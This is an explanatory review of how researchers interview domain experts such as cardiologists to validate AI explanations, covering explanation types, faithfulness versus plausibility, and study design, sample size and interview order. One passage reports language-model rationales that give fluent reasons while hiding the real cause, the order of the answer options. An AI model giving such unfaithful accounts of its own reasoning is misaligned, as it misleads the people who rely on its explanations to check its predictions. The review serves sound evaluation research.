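# Interviewing domain experts to validate AI explanations: design, limits and the risk of confirmation

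## What an expert can and cannot judge about an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Many accurate models, especially neural networks, make each prediction through so many internal calculations that nobody can follow how they reached it. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, procedures that give an account of why a model produced its output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand.

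Researchers can evaluate such an explanation by asking a domain expert, someone trained in the field where the model is used, such as a cardiologist. The expert need not know anything about machine learning. The researcher shows the expert some explanations, asks whether they make sense and would help, and reports the answers as evidence for the method. The strength of that evidence depends on what the expert could know.

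### One patient, four explanations

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) describes a prototype that uses laboratory data to warn clinicians when a patient with heart failure is about to deteriorate. Suppose a similar model uses a chest X-ray as well as blood results. It gives a 74-year-old woman a risk of 38%, compared with an average of 12% across all patients. The software raises an alarm above 25%, so it alerts her cardiologist, who wants to know why.

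A feature attribution answers by giving each input a weight for its share in the output. The commonest method for tables of data is SHAP, which borrows from game theory: it reveals the inputs to the model one after another, in every possible order, and averages how far the prediction moves when each one appears. The shares always add up to the gap between this patient and the average. For this woman the sum might be

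38 = 12 + 14 + 8 + 7 − 3

with 14 points for NT-proBNP (a hormone fragment that a strained heart releases), 8 for creatinine (a marker of poor kidney function), 7 for the X-ray and minus 3 for potassium. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, showed clinicians a bar chart of this kind when they interviewed them about explanation methods.

A saliency map shows the cardiologist where on the X-ray to look, which the 7 points for the X-ray do not. It is a feature attribution for images, drawn as a heatmap over the regions that mattered. Some methods produce it by covering one patch at a time and recording how much the predicted risk changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

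A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have changed the output. If the woman's NT-proBNP had been 900 instead of 2,400, the model would have put her at 24%, just under the alarm threshold. This describes the model's behaviour and is not a guide to treatment. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) points out that current models mostly learn associations. Explaining an association does not necessarily identify a cause.

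The last kind of explanation is the written rationale, a few sentences such as "her heart is under strain and her kidney function is falling, which suggests that fluid is building up". Some systems produce it with a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. Large language models write rationales for their own answers.

### Four properties that come apart

An explanation can be good in several ways, and papers use different words for them. This is the vocabulary used from here on:

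| Property | The question it answers | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately does the explanation reflect what the model actually did? | Fidelity, truthfulness; "correctness" in Nauta and colleagues |
| Plausibility | How convincing is the explanation to a person, given what that person already knows? | Alignment with prior knowledge; "coherence" in Nauta and colleagues |
| Explanation correctness | Is what the explanation says about the case factually right, whatever the model did? | Often treated as part of plausibility |
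| Usefulness | How much does the explanation improve a person's decisions, measured by performance? | Utility |

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still look implausible to an expert. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by the patient information in the background of the image. Suppose the heart-failure model has the same fault, because the sickest patients in its training data came from a ward whose X-ray machine prints a different label. An accurate saliency map will then highlight the label and leave the heart and lungs dark. A radiologist will find the map absurd, but it is faithful, and it exposes a model that will fail at the next hospital. If a researcher blames the explanation method for the radiologist's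 low rating and switches to one that highlights the lungs, the new method will hide the model's fault.

An odd explanation may come from a bad model or from a bad explanation method. Nauta and colleagues stress that people cannot tell which by visual inspection, so looking more closely will not help the radiologist.

Explanations can also be plausible without being faithful to the model. Some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in an image without using the model. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the border of the heart, and a cardiologist could easily take it as evidence that the model was responding to an enlarged heart. Written rationales carry the same risk. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, reproduce an example in which a language model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva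 took a throw-in" was plausible. With the answer options in one order, the model answered that it was plausible because throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it answered that the sentence was implausible because midfielders do not usually take throws. Both rationales are fluent, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was all that had changed.

The correctness of an explanation varies independently of both its plausibility and its faithfulness. A rationale for the 74-year-old might mention a recent weight gain that appears nowhere in her record. This would sound right to any cardiologist, because weight gain is a classic warning sign, but it would be false. If the model misclassifies the shadow of a pacemaker as fluid on the lungs, a faithful rationale will report fluid on the lungs, which is also false. A rationale that gives her kidneys as the cause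 may be true even if the model ignored her creatinine.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical text heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, even though the heatmap is designed to have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The reverse is more common. An attribution that ranks NT-proBNP first may be faithful, plausible and correct, but not help a cardiologist who has already seen that result and acted on it.

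### What the expert has to go on

In an interview, the expert has the case, their knowledge of the field and their own reaction to the explanation, but not the model's computation. Each of the four properties compares the explanation with something, and the expert can judge a property only if they have access to what the explanation is being compared with.

Domain experts cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because they see an account of the computation but not the computation itself, and clinical experience does not help with this. Researchers can test an explanation method on a model simple enough to follow by hand, such as a small decision tree, by comparing the explanation with what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg's view that no human can judge faithfulness, because a person who understood the model would not need the explanation, is therefore slightly too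 strong. But the comparison has to be made by people who can see inside the model, and a clinician's opinion adds nothing to it, just as it adds nothing to computational tests that delete the highlighted inputs and measure whether the output changes.

By contrast, an expert can judge plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a particular person believes. Interviews measure it directly, but only for the expert being interviewed, and another may disagree.

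Experts can partly judge whether an explanation is correct. A cardiologist can see from the record that the patient did not gain weight, or recognise a pacemaker on an X-ray. But if the model has learned a real pattern that cardiology has not yet described, the cardiologist cannot tell whether the explanation is false or merely unfamiliar, and will tend to disapprove either way.

Interviewers ask about usefulness more often than any other property, and the answers are the easiest to misread. Lago and colleagues hold that researchers can assess usefulness only in studies with medical professionals, and suggest having them do the task with and without the explanation to see whether they get better or faster. Researchers therefore need experts as participants whose performance they can measure. A cardiologist who says "this would help me" is predicting how the explanation would affect her decisions.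 She may be right, and her reasons can be valuable to a designer, but researchers still need to measure whether the explanation improves her performance.

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), a study of software that detects irregular heartbeats, twelve cardiologists rated reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Eleven found the explanation of a normal heartbeat plausible, eleven agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this a strong validation of its approach to explanation, but a note to the results more accurately describes the survey as formative and not a prospective clinical validation. The ratings show that most of the cardiologists found the explanation plausible and expected the system to be useful.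 They don't show whether the SHAP values reflected the detection model, or whether the language model's prose reflected the SHAP values.

### Where interviews sit among evaluation methods

The usual classification of the alternatives comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), whose *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* distinguishes three levels of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

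Functionally-grounded evaluation, the cheapest level, involves no human participants. The researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions, on the assumption that short explanations are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this approach once studies with people have validated the proxy, or when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

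Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out what would have to change to alter the output. These studies are cheaper than studies with specialists and can include far more people, so they suit general questions such as which format people understand best under time pressure.

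In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts perform the real task or a shortened version of it, such as doctors diagnosing patients. The researcher measures whether the explanations lead to better error detection, new facts or less discrimination, and compares them with explanations written by human colleagues. This level of evaluation is the most expensive and gives the strongest evidence.

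Expert interviews are hard to place in this scheme. Salih and colleagues count any assessment by specialists as application-grounded. But Doshi-Velez and Kim give the real task as much weight as the real expert, and they place asking people which explanation they find better one level below, as only a "basic face-validity test". A cardiologist who comments on a set of heatmaps is a real expert doing a task meant for lay people. The interview becomes application-grounded only when she has to make a decision that can be right or wrong.

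Lago and colleagues would first check explanations on existing data for consistency, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and ask for clinicians' time only for methods that pass. Saving that time makes sense, but testing plausibility before faithfulness is risky. With their own flawed classifier, this order would reject the accurate saliency map as implausible before anyone had tested whether it was faithful.

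### How often researchers ask experts

Researchers rarely ask domain experts to evaluate AI explanations. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. User studies appeared in 22%, and 23% of those involved domain experts, which comes to about 5% of all the papers. The share is a little higher among papers that apply existing methods to practical problems. Saarela and Podgorelec (2024) reviewed 512 such articles from 2021 to early 2024 in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*. Over 58% did not evaluate their explanations at all, and about 8% used domain experts to do so. In cardiology, Salih and colleagues found expert evaluation in 23 of 213 papers, or 11%.

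Plausibility is a popular criterion even when no expert is present. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) reports, using Nauta and colleagues' data, that 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation (37.6%) used it, more than used any other criterion. Researchers usually measure it by computing how much a heatmap overlaps with a region that a person has marked as important. The paper argues for dropping the criterion.

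In the largest recent count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people of any kind. That figure is almost certainly too low. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user test", "human evaluation" or "user interview", but not "user study", and could have missed an abstract that reads "we interviewed twelve cardiologists". They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Still, Nauta and colleagues found 22% by reading the papers themselves, which suggests that a keyword search can miss many such studies.

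Newer reviews of medicine alone support the same conclusion, though they do not give a comparable percentage. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, narrowed their search to 274 healthcare papers, then excluded 84 that had no user study. They excluded another 18 because the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, as when people without medical training judge a breast cancer prediction. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched up to November 2025 and found 51 imaging studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The yearly number of such studies has grown since 2019.

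The quality of these consultations varies widely. In many of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable, and several papers had only two or three experts. Of the 23 cardiac papers, 11 reported explanations that agreed fully with what the experts expected, and 12 reported partial agreement. None reported an explanation that the experts flatly contradicted, which makes it hard to believe that all 23 tested their explanations seriously. Most of the 23 did not report how many experts took part or how experienced they were, and four relied on a single person.

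## Choosing the question, the experts and the cases

A validation study can produce evidence against an explanation method only if its researchers decide in advance what would count as a bad result. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explainability research rarely states claims that evidence could refute. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Of the respondents, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 11.8% had run a user study. The share who said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality was also 44.1%.

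The same people most often wanted explanations to understand patterns in data, to enhance trust (58.8% each) or to debug a model (52.9%). Agreement with experts is weak evidence that an explanation serves any of these purposes. A pattern that experts already know is not a discovery, and a faulty model can produce explanations that experts like. Trust is a doubtful goal in itself, because a clinician who trusts a wrong prediction more is worse off.

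### Four claims and what would count against them

Researchers who interview experts usually hope to support one of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What the researcher has to collect | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find the explanations plausible | Ratings of real explanations and of sham ones, which carry no information about the prediction | Experts rate the sham explanations about as highly |
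| The explanations expose the model's faults | Experts' verdicts on right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations | Experts who see explanations are no better at telling wrong predictions from right ones |
| The explanations improve decisions | Decisions on the real task, with the prediction alone and with the explanation added | The explanation adds nothing to the prediction |
| The explanations suggest a new hypothesis | A specific pattern that experts think worth testing, and fresh data to test it on | The pattern is absent from the fresh data, or the field already knew it |

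"About as highly" has to be defined as a number. Suppose twelve cardiologists each see a real and a sham explanation of the same prediction and pick the more convincing one. If they were all guessing, there would be a 19% chance that eight or more picked the real one, so eight out of twelve is weak evidence that they can tell the two apart. The chance of ten or more would be only 2%. Writing "at least ten" into the plan before the first interview prevents the researcher from lowering the threshold after seeing the results.

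Claims about plausibility and claims about new hypotheses require opposite interpretations of an expert's surprise. If the heart-failure model gave a large weight to the hour when a nurse drew the patient's blood, most cardiologists would find this implausible. The weight might be a fault, since doctors tend to order blood tests at night for patients they are already worried about, or it might point to something worth investigating. The cardiologists' puzzlement is evidence against the explanation in a study of plausibility, but a reason to look further in a search for hypotheses. A researcher who has not chosen between these aims can report agreement as validation and surprise as insight, so no expert's answer could count against the method.

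### Writing the criteria before anyone sees an explanation

Experts should also say what a good explanation would contain before they see one, because seeing it changes their standard. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts and lay people in nutrition and mathematics teaching for *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. Participants wrote criteria for a language model's answer twice, first from the question alone and then after reading the answer. The experts wrote many of their criteria, especially those meant to prevent misconceptions, before reading the answer. After participants read it, their criteria converged on features it already had.

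An interview about explanations can cause the same shift. A cardiologist who reads a rationale saying that a patient's heart is under strain and kidneys are failing will probably consider how well it handles those two problems. She may not notice that it leaves out the diuretic the patient stopped taking last week. If she had first written down what she wanted to know about the patient, the omission would be obvious.

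A serious objection to fixing criteria early comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), in which people grading a language model's outputs found that they could not state their criteria until they had graded some. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. The paper calls the resulting changes criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they met a new type of bad output, which is simply learning. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour better, and a validation study has to prevent that.

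Practice cases deal with most of the objection. The experts draft their criteria from the patient's record alone, try them on explanations that will not appear in the study, revise them, and then make no further changes. If an expert thinks of another criterion during the real interviews, the researcher records it and reports it separately.

Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) followed this order of work in building *T-FIX*, a benchmark for explanations written by language models. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) settled the criteria for seven tasks. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that age over 65 makes rapid progression and death more likely. A second language model then scores each explanation against these criteria. It splits the text into separate claims and discards any that the input does not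 support or that do not help to explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims under the criteria they bear on and gives each group 1 if it matches the criterion completely, 0.5 if it matches partially and 0 if it does not match. Each claim takes the highest score of any group it belongs to, and the explanation's score is the average over all claims, with discarded claims counted as 0.

Suppose a rationale for the 74-year-old heart-failure patient makes five claims. Two match a criterion completely, and one matches partially because it mentions her creatinine without saying that it has risen. One refers to a weight gain that is not in her record, and one says which ward she is on, which no criterion covers. The score is

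(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5

This average penalises irrelevant and invented claims but not omissions. A rationale with one perfect claim and nothing else would score 1. Researchers who adapt the method for interviews should therefore also count the criteria that an explanation omits.

In January 2026, Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models and scored their explanations against experts' criteria. The scores were mostly between 0.63 and 0.91 in cosmology and psychology, but between 0.30 and 0.56 on sepsis. They showed no consistent relation to accuracy, so an explanation that met the criteria was no sign that the answer was right. This weakens the case for using expert agreement to check a model.

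The criteria are less independent than they appear. To save the experts' time, Havaldar and colleagues had an AI research tool draft each list from the literature and asked the experts to correct it. The experts left about 90% of the draft criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been excellent, or the experts may have found it easier to accept a sensible list than to think of what was missing from it. Havaldar and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by asking the experts to write their own lists before seeing the AI's, which would have taken each expert perhaps an hour more.

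Even a careful list records only what the field already believes. T-FIX therefore measures plausibility, and a real pattern that nobody has described would score 0. Applying the lists to real cases also exposed problems. Cardiology experts objected to a category that treated 30 as an "advanced age", and sepsis experts said diagnosis is more flexible in practice than the scoring rules. A researcher who freezes the criteria should expect a few complaints like these and publish them with the results.

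### Choosing the experts

The expertise a study needs depends on the claim it is testing. A researcher needs people who know the subject best to check whether an explanation is correct, but needs the intended users, who may know less, to find out whether it would convince or help them. Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight*, asked two primary care physicians to judge reports on features of patients' speech, such as sentence complexity. Primary care physicians might well use a screening tool for dementia, but a neurologist or a speech and language therapist would be better placed to say whether the remarks about syntax were true.

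Too much or too little knowledge of AI can also distort an expert's answers. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, all of whom already knew about machine-learning tools and followed developments in the field. Such clinicians can discuss explanation methods in detail, but they may read a SHAP chart more accurately than their colleagues would and may already have views on what explanations are for. A cardiologist who has never seen such a chart might take the 8 points for creatinine to mean that treating the kidneys would lower the patient's risk by 8 points. If she then approves of the explanation, she is approving of her misreading. Two or three comprehension questions on a practice case would reveal the mistake, and the researcher can report results separately for those who passed and those who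 failed.

Seniority affects how much an explanation can add. In *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) found that their explanations changed neither clinicians' trust in the predictions nor what they planned to do next. Their participants were very experienced, and they suggest that less experienced clinicians might have gained more. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose five clinicians who had finished their residency and five still in training. This brings in a wider range of views, but groups of five are far too small to compare juniors with seniors.

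Experts who helped to build a system are poor judges of it. They know what the team hopes to find, and the explanations may already reflect their own preferences. Haghbin and colleagues used one set of recordings to refine the prompts that generate their reports, and physicians then rated reports on another set. The team's description suggests that the same two physicians took part in both stages. If so, they were partly rating their own advice. The team later recruited five clinicians with no part in the earlier work to test usability, and could have asked them to rate the reports as well. *T-FIX* has authors from surgical, cardiovascular, pulmonary and astronomy departments, so some of the experts who confirmed that its scores were sensible were probably authors too. Collaborators are well placed to draft criteria and try out the interview, but outsiders should judge the explanations.

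Researchers usually find outside experts by asking around. Röber and colleagues recruited their eleven Dutch clinicians through networking and word of mouth, and each invitation named the person who had passed on the clinician's details. The interviewer knew none of the clinicians beforehand. The researchers acknowledge that people interested in explainable AI are more likely to accept, so the sample may consist mainly of clinicians with strong opinions for or against it. A busy cardiologist who considers the subject a distraction is unlikely to reply, but she would still be expected to use the system if her hospital bought it.

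Researchers can reduce this bias by inviting everyone on a department's staff list, or a random selection from it, and paying participants for their time. They should report how many people they invited and how many refused. They can also ask those who refuse one quick question, "Would you expect an explanation like this to help you?", to get some idea of whom the study has missed.

### How many experts

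Published advice on how many people to interview is little help by itself. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, found guidelines ranging from about 2 participants to over 400. Most researchers appeal to saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) review the evidence on saturation in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*. Guest and other colleagues had earlier analysed 60 interviews and found that 70% of the 114 themes appeared in the first six interviews and 92% in the first twelve.

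Researchers often declare saturation without showing it. Guest and colleagues propose dividing the number of new themes in the next two interviews by the number found in the first few. If the first four interviews produce 20 themes and the next two add one, the rate of new information is 1/20, or 5%, which meets their looser threshold. Their stricter threshold requires no new themes. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes an alternative rule, in which researchers analyse an initial sample of perhaps ten interviews and stop once three more have added no new themes.

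The number of interviews needed before new themes stop appearing depends on the study. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* concludes that researchers may need more interviews when the questions are loosely structured, when the themes come from the data instead of a prepared list, and when participants know less about the topic. Clinicians, though expert on the patient, are often new to explanation methods, so the usual number of about ten or twelve interviews may be too few for them.

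Information power is an alternative to saturation. *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016) introduced the idea that a study needs fewer participants when each supplies more relevant information. *Determinants of readiness to implement forensic patient-oriented research*, a study of a secure hospital that used this approach, lists what makes a smaller sample sufficient: a narrow aim, participants with highly specific experience, an existing theory to guide the work, rich interviews, and an analysis focused on a single case. Six heart-failure specialists who each spend an hour on one type of alert could meet most of these conditions, while six doctors from different fields giving general opinions about AI would meet hardly any.

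Both ideas help a researcher decide whether she has heard enough to describe the range of views. Neither tells her how common a view is, and that matters when a paper reports that no expert objected. Suppose a share *p* of all cardiologists hold some view and a researcher interviews *n* of them, chosen at random. Each interview misses the view with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of hearing it at least once is

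1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 20% of cardiologists hold a view, the chance of hearing it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% with six interviews and 96% with fifteen. Hearing it once may not be enough, because a single remark could be one person's quirk. Guest and colleagues report that, by Fugard and Potts's method, a researcher needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of hearing a view at least twice if 10% of people hold it.

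The same reasoning works backwards from silence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, ask how common a side effect could be if none of the patients in a small trial had it. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all six cardiologists interviewed approve of an explanation, as many as 39% of all cardiologists might still object. With fifteen, the upper bound is 18%.

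| Experts interviewed | Chance of hearing a view that 20% hold | Chance of hearing a view that 10% hold | Upper bound on objectors if nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 19% | 78% |
| 6 | 74% | 47% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 26% |
| 15 | 96% | 79% | 18% |
| 30 | over 99% | 96% | 10% |

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients took it without harm. Interviewers have even less reason for confidence, because these figures require a random sample, which interview studies of AI explanations hardly ever have. If sceptics decline the invitation, the true share of objectors could be well above the bound. The figures also hold only if everyone who objects says so. Guest and colleagues point out that people may hold views they don't mention in an open-ended interview. A researcher who wants to count objections has to ask every expert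 the same direct question.

### Choosing the cases

A small sample of cases can mislead as badly as a small sample of experts, and researchers have much more control over the cases. The easiest method is to pick them by hand. Hand-picked cases are useful for teaching experts how to read an explanation, but the reasonable-looking examples that Nauta and colleagues found in many papers may have been cherry-picked. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because researchers who have looked at hundreds of explanations naturally remember the ones that made sense.

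A random sample removes that influence and shows experts the kinds of cases they would meet in practice, but it may contain very few errors. If a model is right 90% of the time, ten random cases will include one wrong prediction on average, and none 35% of the time. The experts could then spend an hour on the explanations without seeing what the method does when the model fails.

In a balanced set, the researcher fixes the mix in advance, for example five right predictions, three false alarms and two missed cases, and draws cases at random within each group. This gives the experts enough errors to judge, but the overall approval rate no longer describes ordinary use. Suppose experts approve of 90% of explanations for right predictions and 40% of those for wrong ones. The overall rate would be 65% with equal numbers of each, but 85% in a clinic where the model is right 90% of the time. The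 researcher should report the rates for right and wrong predictions separately, because the 50-point gap between them shows that the explanations, or the predictions beside them, look different to an expert when the model is wrong.

Many studies cannot measure such a gap because they exclude the cases that the model got wrong. Kyrimi and colleagues studied a Bayesian network that predicts whether an injured patient's blood will fail to clot. This type of model links variables by explicit probabilities. Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten cases. They gave their impression of the patient, ranked the information by importance and said what they would do next. They then answered again after seeing the model's prediction, which came with an explanation in half of the cases. Comparing explained predictions with predictions alone is a strength of this design. But before the study began, a group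 of clinicians had reviewed the cases and kept only those that the model classified correctly.

The main result was that 71% of the clinicians' initial responses were "similar" to the explanation, meaning that the explanation included at least half of the factors the clinician had named. Extra factors were not penalised, so an explanation that listed every variable would have scored perfectly. The selection of cases inflates the result further, because when a model and an experienced trauma surgeon reach the same correct answer, they have probably relied on much of the same evidence, such as a haemothorax (blood in the chest) or a low score for consciousness. These ten cases could not show whether the explanation would look equally familiar when the model was wrong.

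The selection of cases also affects an apparent benefit of the explanation. For patients who did develop the clotting disorder, clinicians who saw the explanation rated the likelihood higher than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). Kyrimi and colleagues treat this as an improvement, and it was for these patients, but every warning in the study was correct, so anything that moved clinicians towards the model would have had the same effect. After a false alarm, the same shift would have made their assessments worse. Trust did not change (p = 0.82), nor did the clinicians' planned actions. The researchers suggest this may be because the cases almost always matched what the clinicians expected. One clinician called the tool "reassuring when agrees with my prediction".

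Six years later, the speech study applied the same restriction to more cases. Its model uses recordings of up to 30 seconds to classify speakers as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. A language model then turns SHAP values and measures of the speaker's language into a short report. Haghbin and colleagues selected 70 English recordings, balanced by diagnosis, age, sex and education. All 70 were among the cases the model had classified correctly, and they made up 30% of that group. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 72%.

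The two physicians did not know the model's prediction, the true diagnosis or each other's ratings. They agreed on 98% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Haghbin and colleagues present this as agreement between the physicians, then interpret it as agreement between the physicians and the reports. But two physicians who rejected the same reports would also agree with each other.

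Blinding the physicians could not make up for leaving the classifier's errors out of the sample. The language model receives the predicted diagnosis along with the transcript. If the prediction is right, the model has to find signs of impairment in the speech of someone who is impaired. But it also has to explain the diagnosis when a healthy speaker is misclassified as having Alzheimer's disease, and a fluent model may well find apparent signs of impairment in half a minute of ordinary hesitation. Before using these reports, a clinic most needs to know whether a physician would notice such a mistake. Including some misclassified speakers among the 70 recordings would have taken no more of the physicians' time.

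*HIVE* (2021), a framework for evaluating visual explanations, tests directly whether people can use explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Researchers can run this test only if the cases they choose include incorrect predictions.

Researchers can also choose cases by what the expert expects. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. Researchers can do the same with real cases by asking experts for their own assessment before revealing the model's. The cases then fall into four groups: both the model and the expert are right, both are wrong, only the model is right, or only the expert is right. An explanation can help most when only the model is right and do most harm when only the expert is right, so a set in which both are always right leaves out the cases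 where the explanation matters most.

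## Running the interview so that experts are free to disagree

A well-chosen case is of little use if the cardiologist sees the explanation before forming her own view of the patient, because neither she nor the interviewer can then separate what she thought from what she read. The interviewer can avoid this by revealing the material in stages and asking for her judgement at each one.

### The order of the session

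For the 74-year-old woman with heart failure, whose predicted risk is 38%, the cardiologist first reads the record without any output from the model. She estimates the risk, decides what to do and writes down her reasons in order of importance. Suppose she says 15%, plans no change in treatment and names creatinine as her main worry. The interviewer then shows her the prediction alone, and she raises her estimate to 25%. After that, the interviewer shows her the explanation, which gives 14 points for NT-proBNP and 8 for creatinine. She raises her estimate to 30% and decides to see the patient a week earlier. The interviewer asks open questions last, when they can no longer influence her judgements.

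| Step | What it records | What the researcher loses by skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's own judgement and reasons | What she would have decided without the model, and why | Any way to tell agreement from influence |
| The prediction alone, then a second judgement | How far the number moves her | Any way to separate the prediction's effect from the explanation's |
| The explanation, then a third judgement | Her first reaction, her misreadings and any change of plan | Evidence of an effect, as opposed to her opinion of the explanation |
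| Open questions | Objections that the researcher did not foresee | Those objections |

NT-proBNP was not on the cardiologist's list until she saw it on the chart, and the prediction accounted for 10 of the 15 points by which her estimate changed. If she had seen everything at once, the researcher would have only one estimate of 30% and her agreement that the heart and kidneys were both under strain. The paper could then report that the explanation matched her reasoning. People also revise answers simply because someone asks twice, so in a few cases the interviewer should ask for another estimate without showing an explanation.

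The judgement an expert makes before seeing the model's output matters most, because experts often reach the same answer on their own. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians who received AI recommendations on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time. But they matched it 33% of the time without seeing the recommendation, so the AI can have changed only a small share of their decisions.

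Without that baseline, a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians in Pavia a model's advice on whether to admit COVID-19 patients or send them home. Each clinician saw ten cases, with three kinds of explanation for each, and only then said whether they agreed with the prediction. They agreed in 86% of cases, although the researchers had picked half the cases because the model got them wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

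Bergomi and colleagues suspect that the clinicians relied too heavily on the AI. That is plausible, but a prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and the misclassified patients seem to have been borderline, so some of the clinicians might have reached the model's answer unaided. The researchers recommend that future studies collect decisions before and after each explanation, which would show whether the AI had influenced them.

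Asking experts for their reasons as well as their decisions takes longer but reveals things that ratings miss. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, gave eight physicians case reports of ten patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. The physicians chose a diagnosis, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained the diagnosis in their own words. They then rated three explanations built from a model's output. One gave two features supporting the diagnosis, another was a counterfactual, and the third ruled out the alternative diagnoses.

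In their own explanations, the physicians most often said that the case was typical of the condition, which none of the three templates could express. Next most often, they ruled out the alternatives, yet they gave low scores to the generated explanation that did the same. From the ratings alone, researchers might have concluded that physicians do not reason by exclusion. Together, the ratings and the physicians' own explanations suggest that they objected to how the generated explanation ruled out alternatives, not to the approach itself. In later interviews, they complained that the explanations were not specific enough to the case.

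The explanation that listed supporting features did best on plausibility, but the researchers had given it an advantage. They chose its features with LIME, another feature attribution method. Whenever LIME picked a feature that their medical experts had not already listed as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less important one from the list. The physicians therefore never saw the strange features they might have objected to. The researchers also didn't ask for a second diagnosis, but this probably mattered less, because all eight physicians were right in eight of the ten cases and had little to revise.

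Asking experts to judge first also has a drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray, and the others saw them only after recording provisional findings of their own. The radiologists who judged first agreed less with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their answers, and they rated the AI as less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so some of this disagreement was mistaken.

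The AI in that study gave likelihoods without explanations, and a good explanation might have persuaded more of the participants. Even so, an interview that begins with the expert's own judgement probably underestimates how much an explanation would influence her in a clinic where the prediction is on the screen from the start. This is the safer error for a validation study, which tests whether the explanation can withstand an independent opinion. The researcher should state in the paper that usefulness ratings may be low for this reason.

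### Structured, semi-structured and think-aloud sessions

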